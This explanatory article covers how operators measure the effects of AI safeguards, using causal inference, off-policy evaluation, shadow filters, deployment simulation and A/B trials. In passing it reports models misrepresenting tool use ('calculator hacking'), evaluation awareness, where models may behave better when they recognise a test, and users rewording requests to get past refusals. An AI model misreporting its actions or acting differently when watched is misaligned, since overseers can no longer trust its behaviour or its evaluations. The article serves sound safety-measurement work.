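# Learning the effects of safety interventions in deployed AI systems

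## What does it mean to learn a safeguard's effect by acting?

An AI system in public use, such as a chat assistant, usually runs with safeguards that its operator (the company or agency that runs the product) has added to reduce harm. For example, a filter may refuse a risky request, or a human moderator may review it before the system answers. The operator often has several safeguards to choose from and does not know which prevents the most harm, or for which users and tasks. To learn a safeguard's effect by acting, the operator deliberately varies which safeguard applies to which requests while the system is in use, records each choice, and compares the harm that follows. Clinical trials use the same logic, as do tests in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors.

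There is little evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in knowledge about the real-world effectiveness of technical safeguards. It attributed these partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions, and noted that effectiveness varies over time and between applications. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that safeguards vary in how effective they are and how well they have been proven in real use. The effects of content moderation on social networks are also uncertain, which Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, attribute to costly data and limited experimental control. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score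 AI systems, help little. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, point out that a benchmark score measures how an agent performs, not whether intervening would have changed the result.

A safeguard, or intervention, is a measure that an operator applies to a deployed AI system to reduce harm. The context is whatever the operator knows before choosing a safeguard, such as the product, the kind of user, the task, and the state of the conversation. A safeguard's effect is the difference in outcome between applying it and applying an alternative safeguard to the same cases. A policy is a rule that assigns a safeguard to each context. The assignment probability is the chance that a case in a given context receives a given safeguard.

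### An example with two products

In this invented example, an operator has two products, a chat app and a help desk, and two safeguards. "Block" refuses a risky request, and "review" holds it until a moderator has dealt with it. The two products receive equal numbers of risky requests, and the operator does not know the true rates of harm. The figures are also invented.

| Invented figures | Chat app | Help desk | Both products, equal traffic |
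|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per 10,000 risky requests under block | 40 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Harms per 10,000 risky requests under review | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Share of risky requests sent to review so far | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The ranking may flip because people respond differently to refusals in the two settings. A chat user who meets a refusal can reword the request and try again, and Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts bypass safeguards about half the time. At the help desk, a refusal may end the matter, while a hurried moderator occasionally lets through something that should be blocked.

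Suppose 10,000 risky requests have reached each product. The staff reviewed 9,000 of the chat requests and 1,000 of the help-desk requests, and blocked the rest. The log then contains, on average:

- Review: 9,000 × 0.0030 + 1,000 × 0.0008 = 27 + 0.8 = 27.8 harms in 10,000 requests.
- Block: 1,000 × 0.0040 + 9,000 × 0.0005 = 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 harms in 10,000 requests.

Review is the better choice if the operator must use one safeguard everywhere, even though block looks about three times safer on these totals. If the operator had flipped a fair coin for every request, half of each safeguard's cases would have come from each product, and the totals would have been 19 for review and 22.5 for block. Reviewing in the chat app and blocking at the help desk is better still, at (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5.

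With the current mixture of safeguards, 20,000 requests lead to 36.3 harms, or 18.15 per 10,000. An operator that trusted the log's totals and blocked everything would raise the rate to 22.5, almost a quarter higher, while believing that it had cut harm by more than half.

### Why past records mislead

Review looks bad because the staff sent it most of the chat requests, which lead to more harm than help-desk requests under either safeguard. The product is therefore a confounder, a variable related to both the safeguard a case receives and how the case turns out, so its effect gets mixed up with the safeguard's.

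Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a well-known 1986 comparison of treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a small-puncture procedure for 83%. Yet open surgery did better both among patients with smaller stones, at 93% against 87%, and among patients with larger stones, at 73% against 69%. Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it on 77% of the patients with larger stones, which were harder to treat, and only 24% of those with smaller ones. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling the data reverses a ranking that holds in every subgroup. The two-setting example is not a strict case of the paradox, since review is better in one product and worse in the other, but the confounding works in the same way.

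In the example, the operator could compare block with review inside each product, provided that nothing except the product influenced the choice. But suppose the chat staff also sent the nastier-looking requests to review, on a hunch that nobody logged. The comparison within the chat app would then be confounded too. The operator could not detect this from the log or adjust for it, because adjusting for a confounder requires having observed it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about studies that compare existing AI models, where observational data alone cannot establish that the compared groups are alike in the ways that matter.

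### One case, one outcome

We can state the problem precisely using potential outcomes, a notation the statistician Jerzy Neyman first used in 1923. Each request *i* has two potential outcomes: *Y*ᵢ(review), the harm that would follow if the operator reviewed it, and *Y*ᵢ(block), the harm if the operator blocked it. The effect of reviewing the request instead of blocking it is *Y*ᵢ(review) − *Y*ᵢ(block). Nobody observes this difference, because the operator takes only one of the two actions and the outcome of the other stays unknown.

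Fidone and colleagues get around this by having agents driven by language models hold conversations on a simulated social network, once with moderation and once without, all else equal. An operator can't replay live traffic this way, and returning to the same user later is no substitute. Ding gives the example of a person whose headache persisted without aspirin on one occasion and went away with aspirin on another. These are two different cases when measuring an effect, and the second headache might have gone away anyway. Similarly, an operator that switches from blocking in March to reviewing in April has compared March's requests with April's. To treat the difference as an effect, it must assume that users, attackers and the model itself did not change, which is a strong assumption for AI products.

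What the operator can hope to learn is an average over many requests. The gap between the two groups in a log splits exactly into two parts:

observed gap = effect of review on the reviewed requests + difference in harm between the groups if the operator had blocked both

In the two-setting example, nine-tenths of the reviewed requests came from the chat app. Blocking the reviewed requests would have led to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 harms per 10,000. Review reduced this to 27.8, preventing 8.7 harms per 10,000. The requests that the operator blocked came mostly from the help desk and led to 8.5 harms per 10,000. If both groups had been blocked, their harm rates would have differed by 36.5 − 8.5 = 28. The log therefore shows 28 − 8.7 = 19.3 more harms per 10,000 among reviewed requests than among blocked ones, even though review reduced harm.

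Random assignment removes the 28. A coin flip doesn't depend on the product, the user's intentions or a moderator's hunch, so the two groups are alike, apart from chance, in both logged and unlogged respects. Chance matters when harms are rare. For example, 1,000 blocked chat requests should lead to four harms, but a count of two or six would not be surprising.

Good judgement by staff can make the log less informative about a safeguard's effect. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment worsens the outcome by about 0.5 points on average. When a "perfect doctor" treats only the patients whom the treatment will help, treated patients score 2.17 points higher than untreated ones. When a "clueless" doctor decides by coin flip, treated patients score 0.55 points lower, which is close to the true average effect. Similarly, a moderation team that is good at choosing which requests to review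 may well be protecting its users while making its data a poor guide to the effect of review.

### What a valid comparison assumes

Treating a difference between groups as a safeguard's effect requires four assumptions. First, the safeguard is well defined, meaning that "review" has no hidden versions that differ in how much harm they prevent. Second, assignment is random given the context, so among requests with the same context, only chance decides which safeguard each one gets. Third, every option has a non-zero chance of being assigned in every context where the operator wants to compare it. Fourth, there is no interference, meaning that the safeguard given to one case does not change the outcome of another.

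The phrase "given the context" matters because the odds of each action can differ between contexts. Suppose the operator's 90% and 10% had come from weighted dice rather than from the staff's judgement. The pooled totals would be just as misleading, but the comparison within each product would be sound. Review changes harm by −10 per 10,000 in the chat app and by +3 at the help desk, which averages to −3.5 over equal traffic. Unequal odds are therefore harmless if the operator knows them and compares requests within the same context. But if the staff had reviewed every chat request, the odds of block there would be zero, and no analysis of the log could recover the rate of 40 under block. König and colleagues note that once an analysis adjusts for context, the chance must be non-zero within every stratum, which is a much stronger requirement than a non-zero chance overall.

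The problems caused by vaguely defined safeguards are easier to miss. Ding regards "lowering body mass index" as an ill-defined treatment because diet, exercise and surgery all lower it and may have quite different effects on health. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports tests in which the same model answered the same safety questions with and without a scaffold, the software that organises a model's calls into a larger procedure. Each comparison measures the effect of one scaffold as built, including its internal prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the prompts. Similarly, if an operator's review process also shows the user a warning, a trial measures the combined effect of the review and the warning. That is fine as long as the operator keeps using both.

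Sawarni and colleagues state equivalent assumptions for AI agents, in experiments where a fair coin decides whether each action an agent proposes goes to review or straight to execution. An operator that runs the coin itself guarantees random assignment and a non-zero chance of each assignment, but this doesn't ensure that the safeguard is well defined or that there is no interference. König and colleagues hold that controlled machine-learning experiments usually satisfy all the assumptions by construction, which is plausible for separate training runs but much less so for live users who share moderators.

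### Why the best safeguard can differ by context

An average effect of −3.5 describes neither of the operator's products, and it changes with the mix of traffic. If a share *p* of risky requests comes from the chat app, the average effect of review relative to block is −10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 13*p*. This is positive when the chat app's share is below 3/13, about 23%, and blocking everywhere then beats reviewing everywhere, even though neither safeguard has changed. Reviewing in the chat app and blocking at the help desk is the best policy at any mix, which is a strong reason to estimate effects by context.

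Experiments suggest that a safeguard's effect often differs between actions of the same general kind. In one test by Sawarni and colleagues, a more powerful model reviewed the actions of a customer-support agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5. Reviewing requests to look up information had an average effect near zero on whether the agent completed its task, but reviewing requests to look up account details had a positive effect. In a simulated phone environment with a GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing calls to the time and calculation tools raised the task score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which builds timestamps, raised it by 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

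These subgroup results deserve some caution. The phone experiment covered 49 groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so two or three intervals would exclude zero even if review had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues treat such findings as candidates for a separate trial. Both tests also measured task performance rather than harm.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a sharper reversal in groups of interacting AI agents. The researchers kept the agents' objectives, task and prompt format fixed and changed only the rule about consequences. Agents running on gemini-3-pro were 63 percentage points more cooperative than a reference standard under one rule and 44 points more exploitative than it under another. The researchers had picked this model for close study because its behavior differed most between rules, and several of its patterns reversed in a comparison of seven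 model populations. A safeguard's effect can therefore depend on the model underneath a product, and an operator that upgrades the model has some reason to doubt effects measured on the old one.

### Learning and protecting at once

If an operator suspects that review works better than blocking in the chat app, it protects its users best by reviewing every chat request. But then it learns nothing more about how well blocking works there. To keep learning, it has to block some requests even though blocking looks worse, and the people who sent those requests bear the risk.

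In the two-setting example, a fair-coin trial on all traffic would produce (22.5 + 19)/2 = 20.75 harms per 10,000 requests, against 18.15 under the baseline, the policy already in use. The operator could then move to the best policy, at 17.5. The trial adds 2.6 harms per 10,000 requests and the improved policy prevents 0.65, so the operator would need four times as many requests after the trial as during it to break even. The trial is therefore worthwhile for a product with years of traffic ahead, but not for a short-lived one. It also looks much better if the operator would otherwise have relied on its log and blocked everywhere.

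The first difficulty in learning by acting is thus the extra harm done while the operator learns, which grows when harms are so rare that only a long trial can tell two safeguards apart. The usual measure is regret, the total extra harm compared with having used the best policy from the start. The second difficulty is that safety limits, meaning bounds on harm that must hold during the comparison, apply from the first request, when the operator knows least about the option it is trying. The third is that the calculations above assume separability, meaning that the chat app and the help desk don't affect each other. That assumption would fail if they shared a moderation queue or if one attacker had an account in each.

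## How much can be learned without a live trial?

An operator can learn something about a safeguard before putting any users in a trial. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a safeguard on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Deployment simulation replays past conversations with a new model and measures how often its replies are harmful. These methods are cheaper and safer than a trial, so it makes sense to use them first, but none of them shows how people will respond to a safeguard they have not yet encountered.

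### Reweighting old records

Suppose that weighted dice had produced the misleading log in the two-setting example, so that the operator knows every assignment probability: 90% review and 10% block in the chat app, and the reverse at the help desk. Only one chat request in ten went to block, so each of those requests has to stand in for ten. Dividing each harm count by its assignment probability restores the balance:

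- Review everywhere: 27/0.9 + 0.8/0.1 = 30 + 8 = 38 harms in 20,000 requests, or 19 per 10,000.
- Block everywhere: 4/0.1 + 4.5/0.9 = 40 + 5 = 45 harms in 20,000 requests, or 22.5 per 10,000.

A fair coin would have given the same rates. The log also yields an estimate for a policy the operator has never run, reviewing in the chat app and blocking at the help desk. The estimate is 27/0.9 + 4.5/0.9 = 35 harms, or 17.5 per 10,000.

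The general method is inverse-probability weighting. The estimated harm rate of a policy π is

*V*(π) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *Y*ᵢ · 1[π(*x*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ] / *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of logged requests, *x*ᵢ is the context of request *i*, *a*ᵢ is the safeguard it received, and *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the assignment probability. *Y*ᵢ is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not. The term 1[π(*x*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ] equals 1 when π would have chosen the safeguard that the request actually received, and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore draws only on requests where the old and new policies agree.

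These estimates are noisy because each of the four harms among blocked chat requests counts as ten. If chance had produced two harms instead of four, the estimate for blocking everywhere would have been 12.5, and with six it would have been 32.5. The standard error of the difference between the two safeguards is about 11 harms per 10,000, while the true difference is 3.5. With a fair coin and the same 20,000 requests, the standard error would have been about 6.4, which is much smaller but still too large to detect that difference reliably.

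The way an operator assigns safeguards today therefore limits what it can estimate later. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) examines how a firm can choose its current policy so that the log will support accurate estimates of future ones, sometimes before it knows which policies it will want to compare. This choice also affects how well the current policy performs. An operator that adds randomness for this purpose is already running a small live trial, but the data can help answer many later questions.

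The method also depends on correct probabilities. If the staff had followed their hunches, 90% and 10% would be right for the average request but not for each one, and dividing by them would leave the confounding in place. Probabilities are also hard to work out afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from 23 sessions with a health coach built on a language model, and trained classifiers to estimate how likely the coach had been to pick each tool and each conversational style. By a standard measure of calibration, the estimates were off by about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for style. An operator that mistook a true 10% for 26% would give each harm a weight of less than 4 instead of 10. Storing the probability with each decision avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

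### Adding a model of harm

Another approach, the direct method, fits a statistical model that predicts harm from the context and the safeguard, then averages the model's predictions under the new policy. This avoids large weights, but any error in the model carries over to the estimate.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction for every request, then uses the weighted records to correct it:

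*V*(π) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ { *m*(*x*ᵢ, π(*x*ᵢ)) + 1[π(*x*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ] · (*Y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)) / *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) }

where *m* is the predicted harm. To see how this helps, take block in the chat app, where the true rate is 40 per 10,000. Suppose the operator gets two things wrong. Its model predicts 30, and it believes that 12.5% of chat requests went to block when the true probability was 10%. The 1,000 blocked requests led to four harms, and the model predicted three.

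| Method (invented figures) | Calculation | Estimated harms per 10,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 30 | 30 | −10 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 4/0.125 | 32 | −8 |
| Doubly robust | 30 + (4 − 3)/0.125 | 38 | −2 |

The last error is the product of the two mistakes. The model is off by −10 and the relative error in the probability is 1 − 0.10/0.125 = 0.2, so the error is −10 × 0.2 = −2. If either the model or the probability is right, the product is zero and the estimate is correct on average, which is where the name comes from.

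Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on nine public classification datasets, hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome per case. The direct method misjudged error rates by 6 to 28 percentage points on average, while the other two methods were off by less than one. The researchers also estimated average visits to an internet portal from deliberately skewed samples of about 3.9 million browser records. The doubly robust estimator's typical error was 13.6% lower than inverse-probability weighting's because its estimates were less noisy.

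An operator studying rare harms should expect a smaller reduction in noise. A good model removes the noise that comes from predictable differences between requests, but not the noise in whether a given request ends in harm. This second kind of noise makes up more than 99% of the total for blocked chat requests in the example, when calculated with the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues. The estimator would reduce noise more if the operator had details that closely predict which requests lead to harm. Otherwise, its main benefit is protection against wrong probabilities.

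### Safeguards that nobody tried

Reweighting cannot help where the old policy never used a safeguard. If the staff had reviewed every chat request, the log would contain no harms from blocked chat requests, and the formula would give (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 harms per 10,000 for blocking everywhere, instead of 22.5. The missing 20 is the harm that blocking would have caused in the chat app. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that, in general, the bias equals the expected outcome on the actions that the old policy never took.

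This is worse for safety than for most commercial uses. An operator measuring a benefit, such as clicks or sales, ignores untried options because they look worthless. But an operator that ranks policies by estimated harm will tend to pick those it has no evidence about, because they look perfectly safe.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that existing methods can fail catastrophically on such data, and considers three remedies: removing the untried actions, extrapolating their outcomes, or restricting which policies to consider. In the example, the operator could give up on evaluating block in the chat app, or it could guess the rate there from the help desk data. The guess would be 5 per 10,000, an eighth of the true figure. The doubly robust estimator would be no more accurate, because without records to correct the model, it returns the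 model's prediction unchanged.

### Running a safeguard in shadow

Old records contain no data on a safeguard that the operator has just built. But the operator can run it in shadow, which means recording what it would have done on live traffic while users continue to get the existing treatment. Anthropic did this with a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter's two stages. A check that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic ran the filter in shadow on traffic to its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

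Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported for an earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The two figures measure different things, so the nearly eightfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals of just 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, and the classifiers enforced rules only about chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation. The new filter flags about a third less than that. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the new filter, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

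A flag rate is mainly useful for estimating needless refusals. Few users of a general assistant are trying to build weapons, so most flags are probably mistakes, and the rate of needless refusals cannot exceed the flag rate. Sharma and colleagues report that an early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and an operator could reject such a filter without a live trial. Shadow running also lets the operator measure directly how much computing power a filter uses. The new filter used about a fortieth as much as one of its predecessors.

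A low flag rate is not evidence that a filter protects against harm, because a filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Anthropic tested protection separately by having people try to defeat its filter. These testers' requests are not a sample of ordinary traffic, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many harms the filter prevents.

A shadow deployment shows which safeguard a new policy would choose for a request, but not what would happen next. If the help desk's staff review a request that a shadow filter would have blocked, the operator observes only the potential outcome *Y*(review). The operator does learn where the two policies differ, which can make a later trial smaller. If there is no interference, switching policies makes no difference to requests that both would treat the same way, so the operator can concentrate on the rest.

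### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses real conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.
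2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading procedure for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

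The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading. The data excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. The experiments compared models rather than safeguards, but an operator could also keep the model fixed and replay conversations with a different filter or set of instructions.

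In OpenAI's June 2026 summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, the median forecast of how often a behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Among categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which used difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of 13.

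The comparison somewhat overstates simulation's advantage. The 13 cases come from three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4, the one release where the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results. The older test missed six cases. In three of them, all on extremist content, it recorded no failures for either model and so predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, simulation scores 9 of 10 and the older test 7 of 10. Counting the ties as misses is still defensible, because a test that cannot detect a real increase in extremist content has a serious weakness.

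### Where the forecasts failed

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate was 11, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the behavior became three times as common. When the team went back to an earlier release, GPT-5.1, the automated search in the third step did find the same behavior, so OpenAI could have caught it before that launch. The method may be better at detecting a problem than at predicting how common it will be.

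More generally, simulation did not beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate will stay as it was under the previous model. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and was less accurate mostly where rates changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, because large changes matter most. But an operator doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't choose the better forecast for each category.

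After GPT-5.4's release, the team also replaced its original forecasts for the model because it had improved the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes yet. The team corrected two more errors after seeing the outcomes. With those corrections, simulation still forecast exact rates better than the older test (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory.

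To find the sources of error, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversation prefixes from its own deployment and compared the resulting rates with those seen in deployment. The users' messages came from the right period, so any gap must come from differences between the simulated and real environments, including how tools behaved. To isolate the effect of out-of-date conversations, they then compared GPT-5.4's replies to these prefixes with its replies to older prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulated environment, whereas they can't get future conversations in advance.

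Tool use is the difficult part, because an AI agent that edits files and sends network requests can't safely repeat those actions on live systems. The team instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, and asked a judge model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. However, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the basis of the judge, so the judge may have missed some of the simulator's errors.

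OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The harms in the two-setting example could be that rare. If one message in a thousand were a risky request, even the highest harm rate, 40 per 10,000 risky requests, would amount to one harm in 250,000 messages.

Outside auditors also have no private conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Old chat data like this is a reasonable substitute for studying chat but not agents. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents than in the others.

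### Models that recognise a test

Models are also less likely to detect a test that replays real conversations than an artificial one. They can often recognize artificial tests, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. An operator might then conclude that a safeguard is unnecessary, or that it works better than it does in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured this on GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment, and for any reasoning about how its overseers work.

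| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning concerns oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Simulated traffic is close to real traffic on all three measures, while the older tests are far from real traffic on the first. Models seem to have recognized most of the older tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The last two measures are reliable only if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behavior, which may not be true of future models. They also come from ordinary chat, so they don't show whether an agent would notice that its tools are simulated.

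### What only acting can reveal

Simulation of this kind stops after one reply, which is a serious problem for judging safeguards because it misses what users do next. Suppose the operator replays 10,000 risky chat requests with block in place, and a grader finds nothing harmful in the 10,000 refusals. The estimated harm rate is zero, but the true rate under block in the chat app is 40 per 10,000, because the harm comes later, after users reword their requests and try again. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting a model's misbehavior rather than people's reactions to a refusal. An operator could simulate the users as well, as Fidone and colleagues did for content moderation, but the result would depend on how faithfully a language model imitates a frustrated or determined person.

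*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) works out what replay, logs and a small randomised experiment each contribute when users choose between several language models. Replaying a recorded context through each model shows what it would have written, but not how well that output would have served the user. The log is a biased guide to this because the people who choose a model also judge it differently from those who don't. The experiment provides unbiased scores, which can be used to estimate how replayed outputs would score. A model's value in a context is the average of those estimates. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, replay and the experiment are together enough to estimate this value, and that the log, however large, only reduces the remaining error. The proof covers single exchanges in which the output depends only on the recorded input and chance,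 so it does not apply when users adapt over repeated interactions, such as by trying again after a refusal.

Off-policy evaluation does better here because its records include what people did after real refusals. But those people were responding to the old policy. In the example, the moderators reviewed 10,000 of the 20,000 requests. Reviewing everything would double their workload, and the estimate of 19 harms per 10,000 depends on them remaining just as careful. Shadow deployment can't test whether they would either, since it adds no requests to their queue.

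Attackers' behavior is even harder to predict. Block's rate of 40 in the chat app comes from a period when the app refused only one risky request in ten. People who are refused every time have more reason to look for a way around the block, and more chances to find one. To learn whether they succeed, the operator has to block more requests and measure the harm rate.

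## How are two safeguards compared on live users?

The standard method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two groups, or arms, each with its own safeguard. In a fixed A/B test, the operator chooses the odds and the size of the trial beforehand and does not change them as results arrive. A trial of block against review in the chat app from the two-setting example would go as follows:

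1. Freeze everything except the safeguard, including the model version, its instructions, the filter that identifies risky requests, and the moderators' guidelines.
2. Write down the outcome that will decide the trial, the metrics that must not worsen, the number of requests to collect, and the decision rule.
3. When a user first sends a risky request, flip a coin to choose block or review, and keep that user on the same safeguard throughout.
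4. Measure harm in the same way in both arms.
5. At the planned size, compare the arms as the coin assigned them, even if some users did not receive the intended safeguard.
6. Apply the decision rule.

The fifth step matters if, for example, moderators fall behind at busy times and the app blocks some requests it should have held for review. Dropping those requests would leave the review arm with mostly users from quiet hours, while the block arm would still have users from all hours.

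### Messages, conversations, users or organisations

Randomising messages provides the most units to compare, but a user's retry can land in a different arm from the original request. Suppose the app blocks a request, the user rewords it, and the second attempt is randomly assigned to review. Any harm from that attempt then counts against review, even though the block prompted the user to retry. The same problem arises with randomising conversations if the user retries in a new one. Randomising users keeps most retries in the same arm. If the help desk serves whole companies whose staff share workarounds, the operator may need to randomise companies.

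The operator should count each original request once, together with whatever follows from it, including retries. Suppose 10,000 blocked requests lead to 4,000 retries and 40 harms in total. The correct rate for block is 40 per 10,000. If every retry counted as a new request, the rate would be 40/14,000, or 28.6 per 10,000, and block would look slightly safer than review, which has a rate of 30 per 10,000.

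*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test that randomly assigned users to one of two designs for a conversational assistant, with 1,328 users in one arm and 1,346 in the other. The test measured the share of replies in which the assistant handed the user over to a human or offered to do so. Replies to the same user are not independent, so the uncertainty in these rates depends on the number of users as well as the number of replies.

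### Metrics that must not worsen

A safeguard can reduce one harm and cause another. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies in mental healthcare, cites a case where guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. A trial that measured only dangerous replies would count those endings as successes. The chat-app trial should also track how many harmless requests go unanswered and how long users wait.

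For these metrics, the operator should set the largest deterioration it would accept and check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Finding no significant deterioration is not enough, because a small trial would rarely detect one. In the assistant test, the share of users who solved their problem without a human rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. This is reasonable evidence against a fall of more than two points, but it does not show an improvement.

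A possible rule for the chat app is to adopt review if the interval for the difference in harm lies entirely below zero and the interval for the change in unanswered harmless requests excludes a rise of more than one percentage point. *AgentX* (2026), which describes automated testing of changes to a recommender system, uses three verdicts: keep, extend or discard. A change that breaches a protective metric goes to human review, and it can still proceed if its benefit is large enough. This flexibility suits a recommender system but is riskier when the metric is harm, because people who want to launch a product can usually find a benefit that seems large enough. The operator also needs a rule for when to extend a test, because collecting data until the result looks good will eventually produce a good result by chance. Rules for stopping early and for gradual rollout belong with safety limits.

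### What can invalidate the comparison

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines and a list of threats to validity. It covers trials that randomise people's access to AI and measure the effects on them, but many of these threats also apply to trials of safeguards.

| Threat | How it could arise in the chat-app trial |
|---|---|
| Model version drift | The provider updates the model halfway through. |
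| Changed measurement | The operator replaces the harm grader, so later counts are not comparable with earlier ones. |
| Differential dropout | Blocked users leave the app, and those who stay differ from the reviewed users. |
| Contamination | Blocked users send their requests through a friend's account in the review arm. |
| Wrong unit of randomisation | The operator randomises individuals who share workarounds, and treats their results as independent. |
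| Novelty | Users probe a new refusal message for a week and then lose interest. |
| Short follow-up | The trial ends before users discover a wording that gets past the filter. |

A model update during the test does less damage if it reaches both arms at once. The comparison is still fair, but it averages over two models, one of which is no longer in use. If the update reaches one arm first, the operator cannot separate its effect from the safeguard's.

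The guidelines also recommend choosing a single primary outcome before the trial, because a team with a dozen outcomes can nearly always find one that improved. They recommend using the same instruments to collect data on harms in both arms, and reporting every harm, not only the statistically significant ones. These practices are established in medicine and economics, but the combination is new, and the guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves AI trials.

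### How many requests a trial needs

For two harm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of requests needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *z*₁ depends on how often the operator will tolerate a false alarm and *z*₂ on how reliably it wants to detect a real difference. In a 5% two-sided test, a trial of two equally good safeguards reports a difference one time in twenty, and *z*₁ = 1.96. With 80% power, a trial detects a difference of the assumed size four times in five, and *z*₂ = 0.84. For the chat app, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.003984 + 0.002991)/0.001², or about 55,000 requests per arm.

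The guidelines recommend a stricter 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI's effects but allow a looser one for large trials registered in advance. The last column shows what the stricter threshold would require.

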